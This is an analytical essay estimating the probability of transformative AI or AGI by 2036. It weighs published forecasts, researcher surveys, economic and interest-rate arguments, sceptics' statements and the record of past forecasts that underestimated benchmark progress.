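| Source and date | What arrives | Method | Median | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI | computing power, from the brain | 2052 | over 10% (stated in Karnofsky's summary); about 20% (derived) |
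| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, 2023 | transformative AI | computing power, from scaling laws | 2036 | about 50% (derived) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | trends, with AI speeding up research | before 2030 | nearly 90% in the model, 80% for Halstead, both by January 2035 (stated) |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | model and judgement | 2030 | 76% (stated) |
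| Portfolio, on the survey of December 2024 | machines better and cheaper at every task | survey of researchers | 2042 | about 39% (derived) |
| The same survey | automation of every occupation | survey of researchers | 2098 | about 11% (derived) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | panel majority agrees that AGI exists | repeated panel | about 2057 (2050 if it happens before 2100) | about 13% (derived) |
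| The same panel, superforecasters | the same | repeated panel | about 2053 (2047 if it happens before 2100) | about 17% (derived) |
| The same panel, experts | impact at least as large as agriculture's | repeated panel | after 2040 | below 35% (derived from the stated 35% by 2040) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | conditions of its stronger AGI question | crowd | October 2032 | about two in three (derived) |
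| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | one person's judgement | 2034 | about 55% (derived) |

Kokotajlo's group has moved its medians earlier since March, so his current figure is probably above 76%. The other early forecasts also require careful interpretation, because the Automated Coder is a milestone on the way to transformative AI.

### How many separate opinions are these?

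80,000 Hours concluded from its review that no group of forecasters seems especially reliable, and that together they neither rule in nor rule out AGI in the near future. Several unreliable forecasts can still add up to good evidence if their errors are unrelated, but many of the errors here are probably related.

Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, became more confident because estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he supplied the guesses for all three estimates, and all three rely on the same projection of computing power and research progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views when they chose the inputs, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his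 own inputs.

The connections extend beyond the group. Kokotajlo's doubling time partly reflects Greenblatt's opinion. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, relies on METR's time horizons for his basic argument, and praises the AI Futures Project's work on how quickly AI might improve itself. Metaculus users can read all of them before forecasting. LEAP is connected too, since Murphy and colleagues record a panellist who justified a forecast for 2030 by extending METR's trend. If that trend turns out to be a poor guide to general ability, several of the early forecasts will fail for the same reason.

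The older forecasts also had a common origin. Karnofsky's 2021 table drew on many reports from Open Philanthropy, including Cotra's, and he disclosed that he was the organisation's co-chief executive at the time. Outside specialists had reviewed several of the reports, and machine-learning researchers had reviewed Cotra's. Such review gives some protection against plain mistakes but does not make the reports independent of one another. The AI Impacts respondents are the most separate from the recent discussion because they answered before *AI 2027* appeared, but they therefore lacked almost two years of evidence.

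A forecaster can allow for these connections by weighting groups of sources instead of single rows. Averaging within each group gives about 35% for the two computing models, 25% for the survey, 15% for the LEAP dates, and 66% for Kokotajlo and Alexander together. Adding Metaculus to the last group hardly changes that group's average, and the four groups average about 35%. Leaving out the last group, on the view that its members have persuaded one another, lowers the average to 25%. These averages combine forecasts of different events, and the survey's answers and the computing models' inputs are both old. LEAP's dates for AGI alone would give about half the lower average.

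## Which methods give a chance below ten percent, and how far can they be trusted?

Published forecasts put the chance of transformative AI or AGI by the end of 2036 at roughly 25% to 35% on average. Economists and investors have indirect methods that give much lower chances, based on past economic growth, the share of the economy's work AI can do, long-term interest rates, or how slowly firms adopt new technology.

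### Two centuries of steady growth

Karnofsky is especially sceptical that transformative AI will arrive by 2036 because economic growth has been a few percent a year for two centuries, and AI that automated science and technology might raise it to 100% a year or more. If such a change were close, growth should already be speeding up, but when he wrote in 2021 it was stagnating in the richest countries. Growth was still ordinary in August 2026, when an investment chief quoted in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) called US growth of 1.5% to 2% solid.

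The formula that Davidson applied to AI research can put a number on this objection. If each of the 200 years counts as a failure to break out of steady growth, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 10 ÷ (1 + 200 + 10), or 4.7%, of a break within the next ten. Starting with a 1% chance for the first year, instead of Laplace's 50%, gives 3.2%.

The usual reply is that 200 years is too short a record. Growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a report for Open Philanthropy, projected that acceleration to reach explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. In another report, also for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year and asked how likely it was by 2100. He concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible. Karnofsky infers that the last two centuries could be a "blip" that new technology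 might soon end.

This reply relies on rough reconstructions of ancient economies, and an accelerating curve has already failed to describe the last 200 years. Karnofsky himself warns against putting too much weight on the projection. Even if Roodman's curve is right, the window it projects for explosive growth starts in 2043, seven years after the 2036 deadline. His work is a good answer to someone who thinks explosive growth this century is absurd, but it does little to answer the objection to explosive growth within ten years.

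The lack of a speed-up in growth so far is weaker evidence than it seems, because growth could look ordinary in 2026 even if AI were going to transform the economy in 2035. Suppose growth would already be faster in half of the scenarios where AI transforms the economy by 2036, and in 5% of the scenarios where it doesn't. Seeing no speed-up would then lower a 30% chance of transformation by 2036 to about 18%.

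### Adding up the tasks that AI can do

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated AI's effect from the bottom up in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the productivity gain for a whole economy is the share of its tasks that a technology affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. His calculation multiplies four numbers:

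- 19.9% of work, by value, consists of tasks that AI could help with;
- firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those tasks within ten years;
- AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task;
- labour makes up about 57% of the cost.

The product is about 0.7%, spread over ten years.

Acemoglu took the 27% from experiments with early AI assistants and held it fixed for the whole decade. His calculation therefore estimates what firms would gain by adopting AI of roughly that quality, and it can't give a probability that AI will become much better.

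*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8% in its experiments with consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. Ten more years at that rate would cut the time to 43% of what it is now. The paper puts the resulting average productivity gain at 175%, and multiplies it by Acemoglu's 19.9% and 57% to get a gain of about 20% over ten years. That calculation leaves out his 23%, the share of tasks on which firms would find AI profitable. Including it lowers the gain to 4.6%, which is still more than six times his result.

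A 20% gain adds about 1.8 percentage points a year, nearly enough to double growth of 2%. That is close to the mildest of Ord's illustrations of transformative AI, a doubling of the rate of technological progress, but far below 30% growth. The calculation also keeps the share of affected tasks at 19.9%. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, puts the maximum share that AI could automate at 40% to 80%. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable for the large changes that matter most here.

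Other economists expect more than Acemoglu does. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) collects published estimates, including a 2025 model in which AI adds 1.4 or 1.7 percentage points to annual global growth. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports a survey of European economists about the following decade. In that survey, 64% chose the answer that AI would raise global growth to 4–6%, although many added that they expected a smaller rise, and 36% expected no change. The survey offered no answer close to explosive growth.

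Economists whose models allow AI to improve disagree about whether the hardest tasks would hold back everything else. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Charles Jones argues that such "weak links" could prevent an acceleration even if AI automated much of research. In a 2026 model by Davidson and his co-authors, growth can still run away if automation advances fast enough.

Tasks that AI can't do limit how far output can rise, but whether the rise happens within a decade depends on how fast the other tasks are automated. If every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does 80% of them for free, people can concentrate on the remaining 20% and output can rise at most fivefold. A fivefold rise over 50 years is growth of 3.3% a year, but over ten years it is 17% a year.

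*GATE* (2025), another growth model, ties the share of tasks that AI can automate to the computing power behind it. The modeller has to supply the computing power needed to automate essentially every task, much as Cotra had to estimate what transformative AI would require. A growth model that allows AI to improve depends on the same unknown as the AI forecasts, so it gives no separate reason for a low figure.

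### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, and the interest on long-term government bonds reflects what they expect over decades. The real interest rate is the return above inflation. In a widely discussed forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that this rate would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. They used a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate. ρ (rho) measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ (sigma) measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. Either belief reduces the savings available to lend, which raises interest rates. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the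 real rate from 3% to 31%.

To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. They then calculated how far different forecasts would raise the real rate on a 30-year bond.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
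|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and rates in their data had never passed 5%. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years.

Rates have since risen by 1.6 points. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, gives a 30-year real rate of 3.19% for 23 November 2026. If expectations about AI caused the whole rise, the model would imply roughly a 25% chance of transformative AI within twenty years and a 10% chance within ten. Few analysts would attribute the whole rise to AI. Strategists at the bank ING, cited in Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*, attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through hopes of faster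 growth. A fifth of 1.6 points corresponds to about a 2% chance within ten years. A forecast like Ord's, which is near 50% within ten years, would imply a real rate of about 8%.

These figures apply only to explosive growth or extinction, because the model contains no milder kind of transformative AI. Suppose investors were certain that growth would double from 2% to 4% ten years from now. Growth would average 3.3% over the life of a 30-year bond, so the formula would predict a real rate only 1.3 points higher, which is less than the rise since 2022. Bond prices therefore give no reason to doubt that AI will double the rate of progress within a decade.

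The historical evidence in the post has also become harder to interpret. In past data, a ten-year real rate of 1.6% went with US growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the UK's rate of −0.2% went with growth of 0.7%. Extending a straight line through those two points to the US rate of 2.78% in November 2026 gives growth of almost 4%. Chow and colleagues warned that they were taking such numbers far too seriously. In four years, the same method has gone from showing no sign of AI to forecasting that US growth will roughly double, while investors still disagree about why rates rose.

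Rising bond yields have plenty of other possible causes. By mid-August 2026 large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, had issued almost $220 billion of bonds, against $108 billion in all of 2025, and the US government was borrowing about 6% of GDP. Analysts who spoke to Robertson also cited expected rate rises by central banks. In *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026), a JPMorgan strategist suggested that lenders might be anticipating a productivity boom, and said this explanation was getting less attention than the others. In one week of November the ten-year real rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point, which *US-Anleihen* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, attributes to expectations of a stricter Federal Reserve. In the model, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises the 30-year rate by only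 half a percentage point, so ordinary news about monetary policy can easily hide the effect.

News of powerful AI might not even push interest rates up. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US Treasury yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading laboratories released major models. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and were still lower 15 trading days later. In their simple model, each release led investors to lower their estimate of the annual probability of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.132 percentage points, to expect slower growth, or both.

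Fifteen such cuts, if none wore off, would add up to about two points, so investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2%. That is the figure from Cotra that Chow and colleagues thought investors didn't believe. If the whole effect was instead on expected growth, investors with ordinary attitudes to risk would have cut their growth forecasts by about two points, nearly all the growth they would have expected. Both readings are hard to accept, so something else probably contributed to the falls.

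The ten-year yield also fell in October 2026, despite two reports of unexpectedly high inflation. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the fall to fears about growth. In theory, AI can also lower interest rates by making the future more uncertain, because cautious people may save more even though they expect to be richer on average. An abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free rate still falls to near zero. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) raises another objection, that economic growth can take different forms. For example, someone who expects cures that aren't yet on sale has a reason to save for them.

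Share prices are a worse gauge. Fast growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today, and fear of extinction also lowers prices. In August 2026 stock markets were at record highs while chip makers' shares had fallen by more than 20%, so both optimists and pessimists about AI could find support in share prices.

The remaining defence of the argument is that anyone who thinks investors are wrong can bet against them. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in interest rates would be worth about $1 trillion to people betting against US government bonds, and they doubted that professionals would leave so much money unclaimed. Someone who made this bet at the end of 2022 through a fund of long-dated, inflation-linked bonds would have gained roughly 30% before costs. But the gain probably came mostly from government debt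 and monetary policy, so it doesn't show that the bettor was right about AI.

For prices to reflect professionals' judgment, the professionals must also be paying attention. In September 2026, days after Amodei called for slower AI development, GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening, just wait* told bond investors to worry about government borrowing, oil and inflation rather than losing control of AI. That is sensible advice for a fund manager whom clients judge every quarter, but it suggests that few of the people setting these prices have tried to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

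### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI methods, once invented, still have to be built into useful products and adopted across the economy. They expect these later steps to take decades, as they did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around them.

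*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* lists some of the obstacles for AI. Even when an AI can do a task, the firm still bears the costs of checking the output, guaranteeing its quality, accepting legal liability for mistakes and fitting the system into everything else it does.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about when AI will have its effects, so how much it changes the ten-year probability depends on how long those effects take to follow the capability. Suppose sufficiently capable AI has a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, spread evenly over the ten years, and the wait for its economic effects is equally likely to end in each year that follows.

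| Median delay before the effects | Chance of the effects by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% |
| 5 years | 16% |
| 10 years | 10% |
| 20 years | 5% |

A person can therefore agree with the forecasters about AI progress and still put the chance of its economic effects arriving within a decade below 10%, if the typical delay between the two is longer than ten years. Delays that long were common for earlier technologies, which people had to install and learn to use. AI that matched skilled workers could do some of that work itself, which is a good reason to expect a shorter delay, but liability rules and the need for customers to trust the results would remain.

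Some of the most important effects of AI need little adoption. An AI company can use its own systems for research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to buy them. AI that could take over from humanity would also be dangerous before it was widely adopted, because the danger begins with its capabilities. Slow diffusion lowers the probability of mass unemployment or 30% growth by 2036, but it hardly changes the probability of AGI.

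### Which low figures are credible?

A low figure deserves real weight in a mixture if its method forecasts the event in the definition and can give a high figure when that event is close. A method that would give 3% whether transformative AI was ten or a hundred years away can supply a starting point, but its 3% is not evidence that transformative AI is far off.

| Method | Figure for the end of 2036 | Explosive growth | Doubled rate of progress | AGI |
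|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 3–5% | as a prior only | no, too small a break | no |
| Acemoglu's task estimate | none, since it holds AI's abilities fixed | no | no | no |
| Real interest rates | about 2–10% | weakly | no | no |
| Slow diffusion | about 5–25%, depending on the delay | yes | partly | no |

Interest rates meet the second condition in principle, because rates of 8% would have been a striking warning, but the signal is weak because people disagree about whether AI news raises or lowers rates. Slow diffusion does best, because its estimate rises and falls with the forecast of AI progress that goes into it. It still needs an estimate of the delay in adoption, which nobody has measured for AI that can do most of a person's job.

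Someone who uses "transformative AI" to mean explosive growth can therefore defend a figure below 10% for reasons unrelated to doubts about AI research. None of the four methods applies if the term means AGI or AI that could take over. Davidson's prior forecasts AGI, but its figure, originally 8% and now about 5%, is also only a starting point.

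## What chance do skeptics' own forecasts imply?

Growth records and interest rates can't justify a tiny chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Sceptics might have better reasons for one, but most of the well-known ones either give dates that leave a sizeable chance of AGI by then or give no date. The clearest exception is the writer Yarrow Bouchard, who puts the chance below 1 in 10,000 and explains why in detail.

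### From a remark to a probability

Skeptics usually give their timelines in words rather than probabilities, and the same words can imply very different probabilities. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that AGI was about a decade away. The word "about" suggests that a decade is his median, in which case the chance within ten years of the remark is 50%, however wide his uncertainty. If a decade is instead the earliest date he takes seriously, the chance may be nearer 10%, and if it is the latest, nearer 90%.

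Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks AGI will need different methods from today's language models, has made statements that imply quite different chances. The web page *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* quotes him, without a date, as expecting human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. If a decade is his median, the chance within ten years is 50%. In a 2024 interview he said that his own research plan would need at least a decade and probably much more. If that puts his 10th percentile at ten years and his median at 20 or 30, a lognormal curve through those points gives a 15% to 20% chance by the end of 2036.

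LeCun has also told people to distrust anyone, himself included, who claims to have found the secret of AGI and promises to deliver it within ten years. That is good advice, but a person can follow it and still think there is a one-in-five chance that somebody will succeed in that time.

Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner with his own plan for reaching AGI, estimated in 2024 that there was a 25% chance researchers would understand intelligence by 2030. If the annual chance stays the same, the cumulative chance reaches about 44% by the end of 2036. However, he may have meant the theory of intelligence, and a working system would take longer. He also described 2030 as a goal to strive for, knowing that the effort would probably fail.

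Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, endorses a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2026 Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, and a few months later he changed his estimate to about 2030. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) sided "100%" with the earlier statement, which he took to mean 2031 to 2036, and predicted no AGI this decade.

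Taken literally, Marcus's endorsement of Hassabis's forecast implies a better-than-even chance of AGI by the end of 2036. If most of his probability lies between 2031 and 2036, the chance is about 90%. If the range shows only where his median might fall, a lognormal with σ = 1 gives between 54% and 78%. He probably meant a lower chance, since he also wrote that AGI is not even close, and he may have been endorsing Hassabis's reasons more than his dates. "Not this decade" is compatible with either a 5% or a 60% chance by 2036.

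Marcus also shares Hassabis's definition, one of the strictest, which requires a system to be able to invent a theory like general relativity, found a new genre of art and match the physical skill of elite athletes. AI that could do none of these might still double the rate of technological progress. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus rejected Musk's claim that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and offered to bet a million dollars against it. He again rejected an early date without giving a later one. Hassabis has moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), so he no longer supports the range that Marcus took from him.

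The forecast by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is easier to interpret because he gave a median. Ord's essay for Forethought uses him as its example of long timelines, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which Ord counts as 20 years away. A lognormal with that median, starting in 2025, gives a 15% chance by the end of 2036 at σ = 0.5, 30% at σ = 1 and 37% at σ = 1.5. The narrowest curve is hard to believe because even the narrower forecasts in Epoch AI's 2023 collection are as wide as a curve with a 20-year median and a σ of about 0.8, which gives 27%.

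Patel doubts that today's AI can learn on the job. But his median date for AI that can is 2032, which by the same method implies about a two-in-three chance by the end of 2036.

Other critics have attacked current methods or short timelines without giving a date. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize to measure progress towards AGI, said on Patel's podcast that OpenAI had set that progress back by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet writes in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet considers language models a dead end that takes money from better ideas. But we can't get an arrival date from the length of a delay without knowing when AGI would otherwise have arrived.

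James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, argued in 2025 that benchmark scores are a poor guide to research ability. He found the case for AGI within three to five years unconvincing, and he expects the practical effects of language models to take decades. One of the two writers he was criticising replied that he also thought AGI in a strict sense unlikely by 2030, but that AI could make technology advance perhaps ten times faster without being superhuman at everything. Even if Fodor's argument is entirely right, it doesn't settle how likely transformative AI is by 2036.

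| Person and date | What arrives | Statement | Implied chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, undated | AGI | about a decade away | about 50% |
| LeCun, 2024 | human-level AI through his own plan | at least a decade, probably much more | 15–20% |
| Sutton, 2024 | an understanding of intelligence | 25% by 2030 | about 44%, less for a working system |
| Marcus, 2026 | AI with every human ability, physical skill included | not this decade; sides with a range of 2031–2036 | 54% to about 90% if taken literally, otherwise unknown |
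| Erdil, reported in 2026 | full automation of remote work | median 2045 | about 30% |
| Patel, reported in 2026 | AI that learns on the job as people do | median 2032 | about two in three |
| Chollet, undated | AGI | no date | none |
| Fodor, 2025 | AGI | unconvinced by three to five years | none |

### When "long" means ten to twenty years

Most of these dates fit Toner's observation in her newsletter *Rising Tide* (2025) that defenders of "long" timelines now often mean ten or twenty years. Counting from April 2025, when she wrote, and with σ = 1, a ten-year median gives a 56% chance by the end of 2036 and a 20-year median gives 30%. If ten to twenty years is instead an 80% interval, the chance is about 25%. Toner recalls a 2016 post, evidently Karnofsky's, that argued in 8,500 words for a chance above 10% by 2036. Today's typical long timeline implies at least twice that 10%.

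The observation holds for sceptics who name a date, but nobody can test it on the others, who may expect AGI to take a very long time or think that predicting a date is pointless. A reader of the essay's forum copy objected that timelines had shortened only among the people Toner knows in tech circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader acknowledged that physicists may not know the latest AI, but suspected that people in tech badly underestimate how hard physics is.

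The physicists' laughter is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but Toner's sample is also narrow. Surveys of AI researchers cover a broader group and put the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 11% to 39%, depending on the question.

### A forecast below one in ten thousand

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. She has since called AGI "much less than 0.01% likely in the next decade". By AGI she means a system that is at least as reliable, adaptable and creative as a person, and that needs no more examples than a person to learn something.

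Her first reason is that AI learns slowly. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, reached the top league of the video game *StarCraft II* in 2019 after studying 971,000 games played by people and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously assumes that a human professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or 23 years in total. AlphaStar still needed over 2,500 times as much practice.

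She also argues that a skill learned in this way stays fixed. AlphaStar stopped learning when its training ended, but its opponents kept learning. Some leading players suspected that its results levelled off because the few players at the top met it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. Bouchard thinks the program would be the favourite in a best-of-five match, but the human would be the favourite in a best-of-100 match played over a month. Nearly every job also changes over time, so she thinks a system that can't adapt quickly has not really learned the job.

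Finally, she denies that more data and computing power can make up for slow learning. She cites a calculation by Ord that scaling up the trial-and-error training of language models by as much again as it has already been scaled up would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Many skills also leave few records to train on. Psychotherapy sessions, for example, are private, and even professors struggle to show real ones to their students. She also wrote that language models had absorbed most of human writing without producing one correct and novel idea in any academic field.

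These are serious objections to the claim that scaling alone will produce AGI, but they are much weaker grounds for a figure near zero. Ord did the electricity calculation and still has a median of 2038. AlphaStar's ratio comes from a single game, so it is weak evidence of how much data a language model needs to learn its next skill. In January 2026 Hassabis granted that AI was solving Erdős problems, open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although he didn't count that as true invention. In October 2025 Bouchard wrote that she did not expect AI to improve rapidly at agentic tasks, in which a system acts on a computer over many steps. A year later, according to Tom's Guide, Hassabis brought his date forward partly because of progress on such systems.

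Hassabis also agrees with much of Bouchard's diagnosis. He says AI still needs continuous learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning. Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists six gaps: planning in nested steps, continual learning, learning from video, learning from few examples, coping with the unfamiliar, and reliability. Two people can therefore broadly agree on what is missing while one expects AGI in three years and the other in many decades, because they disagree about how long the missing pieces will take.

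### Where does so small a number come from?

Bouchard first expressed her forecast as a comparison, without deriving it from a model. She said AGI by 2032 was less likely than a third-party candidate winning the US presidency, which she put at 0.1%. In November 2025 she found that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given an independent candidate a 1 in 5,000 chance in 2016, and she lowered her figure for AGI to below 0.02%. When a reader objected that the two events are unrelated, she answered that her sense of AGI's chances had not changed, only the number she used to express it, and that any precision in this area is an illusion. The difference between her 0.1% and her 0.01% therefore carries little information.

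Treating her six problems as independent could give such a number. If each had a one-in-five chance of being solved by the end of 2036, the chance of solving all six would be 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%. But she describes links between them. She relates AlphaStar's need for so many examples partly to its difficulty with nested planning, and she thinks that better prediction of video might give AI a better grasp of concepts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one discovery would solve all six, and a 20% chance that researchers would make it by then if it exists. That possibility alone gives a 2% chance of solving all six, about 300 times the chance if the problems were independent.

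Her uncertainty about later dates also fits badly with her certainty about the next ten years. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* concludes that nobody can say whether AGI is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away. A lognormal with a 60-year median and σ = 1 gives a 4% chance within ten years. To bring that down to 0.01%, σ would have to be about 0.48, which gives an 80% interval from 32 to 111 years. A person could hold that view, but it assumes we know roughly the earliest date AGI could arrive, with hardly any chance that it comes much sooner than three decades from now.

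### Could a new method reach AGI in seven years?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also doubts that language models will scale to AGI, so most of Bouchard's case against them did not challenge his view. But in late 2025 he disputed her claim that even if researchers found a better method soon, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

Byrnes asked how someone in 2018 would have reacted to an accurate forecast of the next seven years of language models. The forecast would have been that a method known from a paper or two would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers, and that AI, which could not yet pass an eighth-grade science test, would pass doctoral exams and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thinks almost anyone would have called that extremely unlikely. A new method today would also start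 with far more computing power and better software than language models had in 2018.

Bouchard answered that the example fails whether or not language models lead to AGI. If they do, they have not reached it in seven years, and believers in short timelines expect them to need two to seven more. If they don't, their history shows that a field can make a lot of progress in seven years, which she already accepted, but not that it can make enough. She gave examples of longer timelines. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the current boom, came 42 years after the invention of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. LeCun's estimate for his own plan comes to at least 12 years from the paper that set it out. She also argued that unusual ideas rarely attract funding, and another reader doubted that software tuned for today's models would help a very different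 successor much.

Byrnes agrees that getting from a method's first obscure paper to superintelligence takes much longer than seven years. But he thinks the method that finally works may already be ten years old, with a few researchers developing it unnoticed. The forecast then depends on how long superintelligence takes to arrive once the method starts to impress people, which he guesses could be between zero and two years. He said he would not have objected if she had put the chance below 20% instead of below 0.1%. If his 20% covers arrival by late 2032 and the annual chance stays constant, it allows up to about 30% by the end of 2036.

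Bouchard replied that she had given no number for that step, and that her view of it was an intuition from watching the field. She agreed that the overall chance also depends on whether someone has already had the right idea, which she called basically unknowable.

This concession undermines her figure more than Byrnes's 2018 example does. If there is a 25% chance that the right idea already exists, and a 10% chance that it leads to AGI by 2036 if it does, the combined chance is 2.5%. To get below 0.01%, she would need to put each chance at around 1%, and it is hard to be 99% sure of something unknowable. Her historical examples are a good reason to make the second number small, since most ideas in AI have taken decades to produce results, but they don't show how many of those decades have already passed.

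### Does doubt about language models make the chance small?

A sceptic about language models still has to say how likely other routes are. The total chance is:

P = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the probability that scaling up language models is enough to reach AGI. If it is enough, a is the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2036. If it isn't, b is the probability that researchers reach AGI by then with some other method or with a major addition to language models.

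Suppose a skeptic sets q at 10%, a at 70% and b at 10%. The total is 7% + 9%, or 16%. Setting q to zero lowers it only to 10%, because the total then equals b. LeCun's 2024 remark about his own plan implies a b of 15% or more. To reach Bouchard's figure, a skeptic would have to set both q and b very close to zero. With a at 70%, q would have to be below about 1 in 7,000 even if b were zero.

Doubt about language models could lower b as well. If investors lost faith in AI, the money and computing power that Byrnes expects a new method to inherit might disappear. Bouchard expects the valuations of AI companies to crash. But researchers evidently separate doubt about language models from doubt about new methods. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Yet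 the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042. The surveys had different respondents, but if the two groups were at all alike, many researchers expect something beyond today's methods to arrive within two decades.

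## Have past forecasts underestimated AI progress, and should present ones be corrected?

Many of the people whose forecasts are used to estimate the chance of transformative AI within ten years have forecast AI progress before, and some of those earlier forecasts can now be checked. If they usually err in one direction, an outsider could correct their current dates, and the correction could be large. At σ = 1, a 20-year median gives a 24% chance of arrival within ten years. If AI tends to arrive in half the forecast time, the corrected median is ten years and the chance rises to 50%.

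### Misses on the slow side

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest that offered professional forecasters prize money to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems that his research group had released. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the best model scored 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions.

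The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until June 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly bold. Models passed 50% in about ten months instead of the almost four years they expected. The contest's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain part of the MMLU miss. It doesn't explain the MATH miss, because Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for an unrestricted forecast of the 2026 score. The actual result, 50.3%, was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Luck did make the MATH miss larger, since the result came out on the day the question closed.

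Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose estimates of Cotra's inputs implied such late dates, also underestimated AI progress. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. For the scores that AI reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

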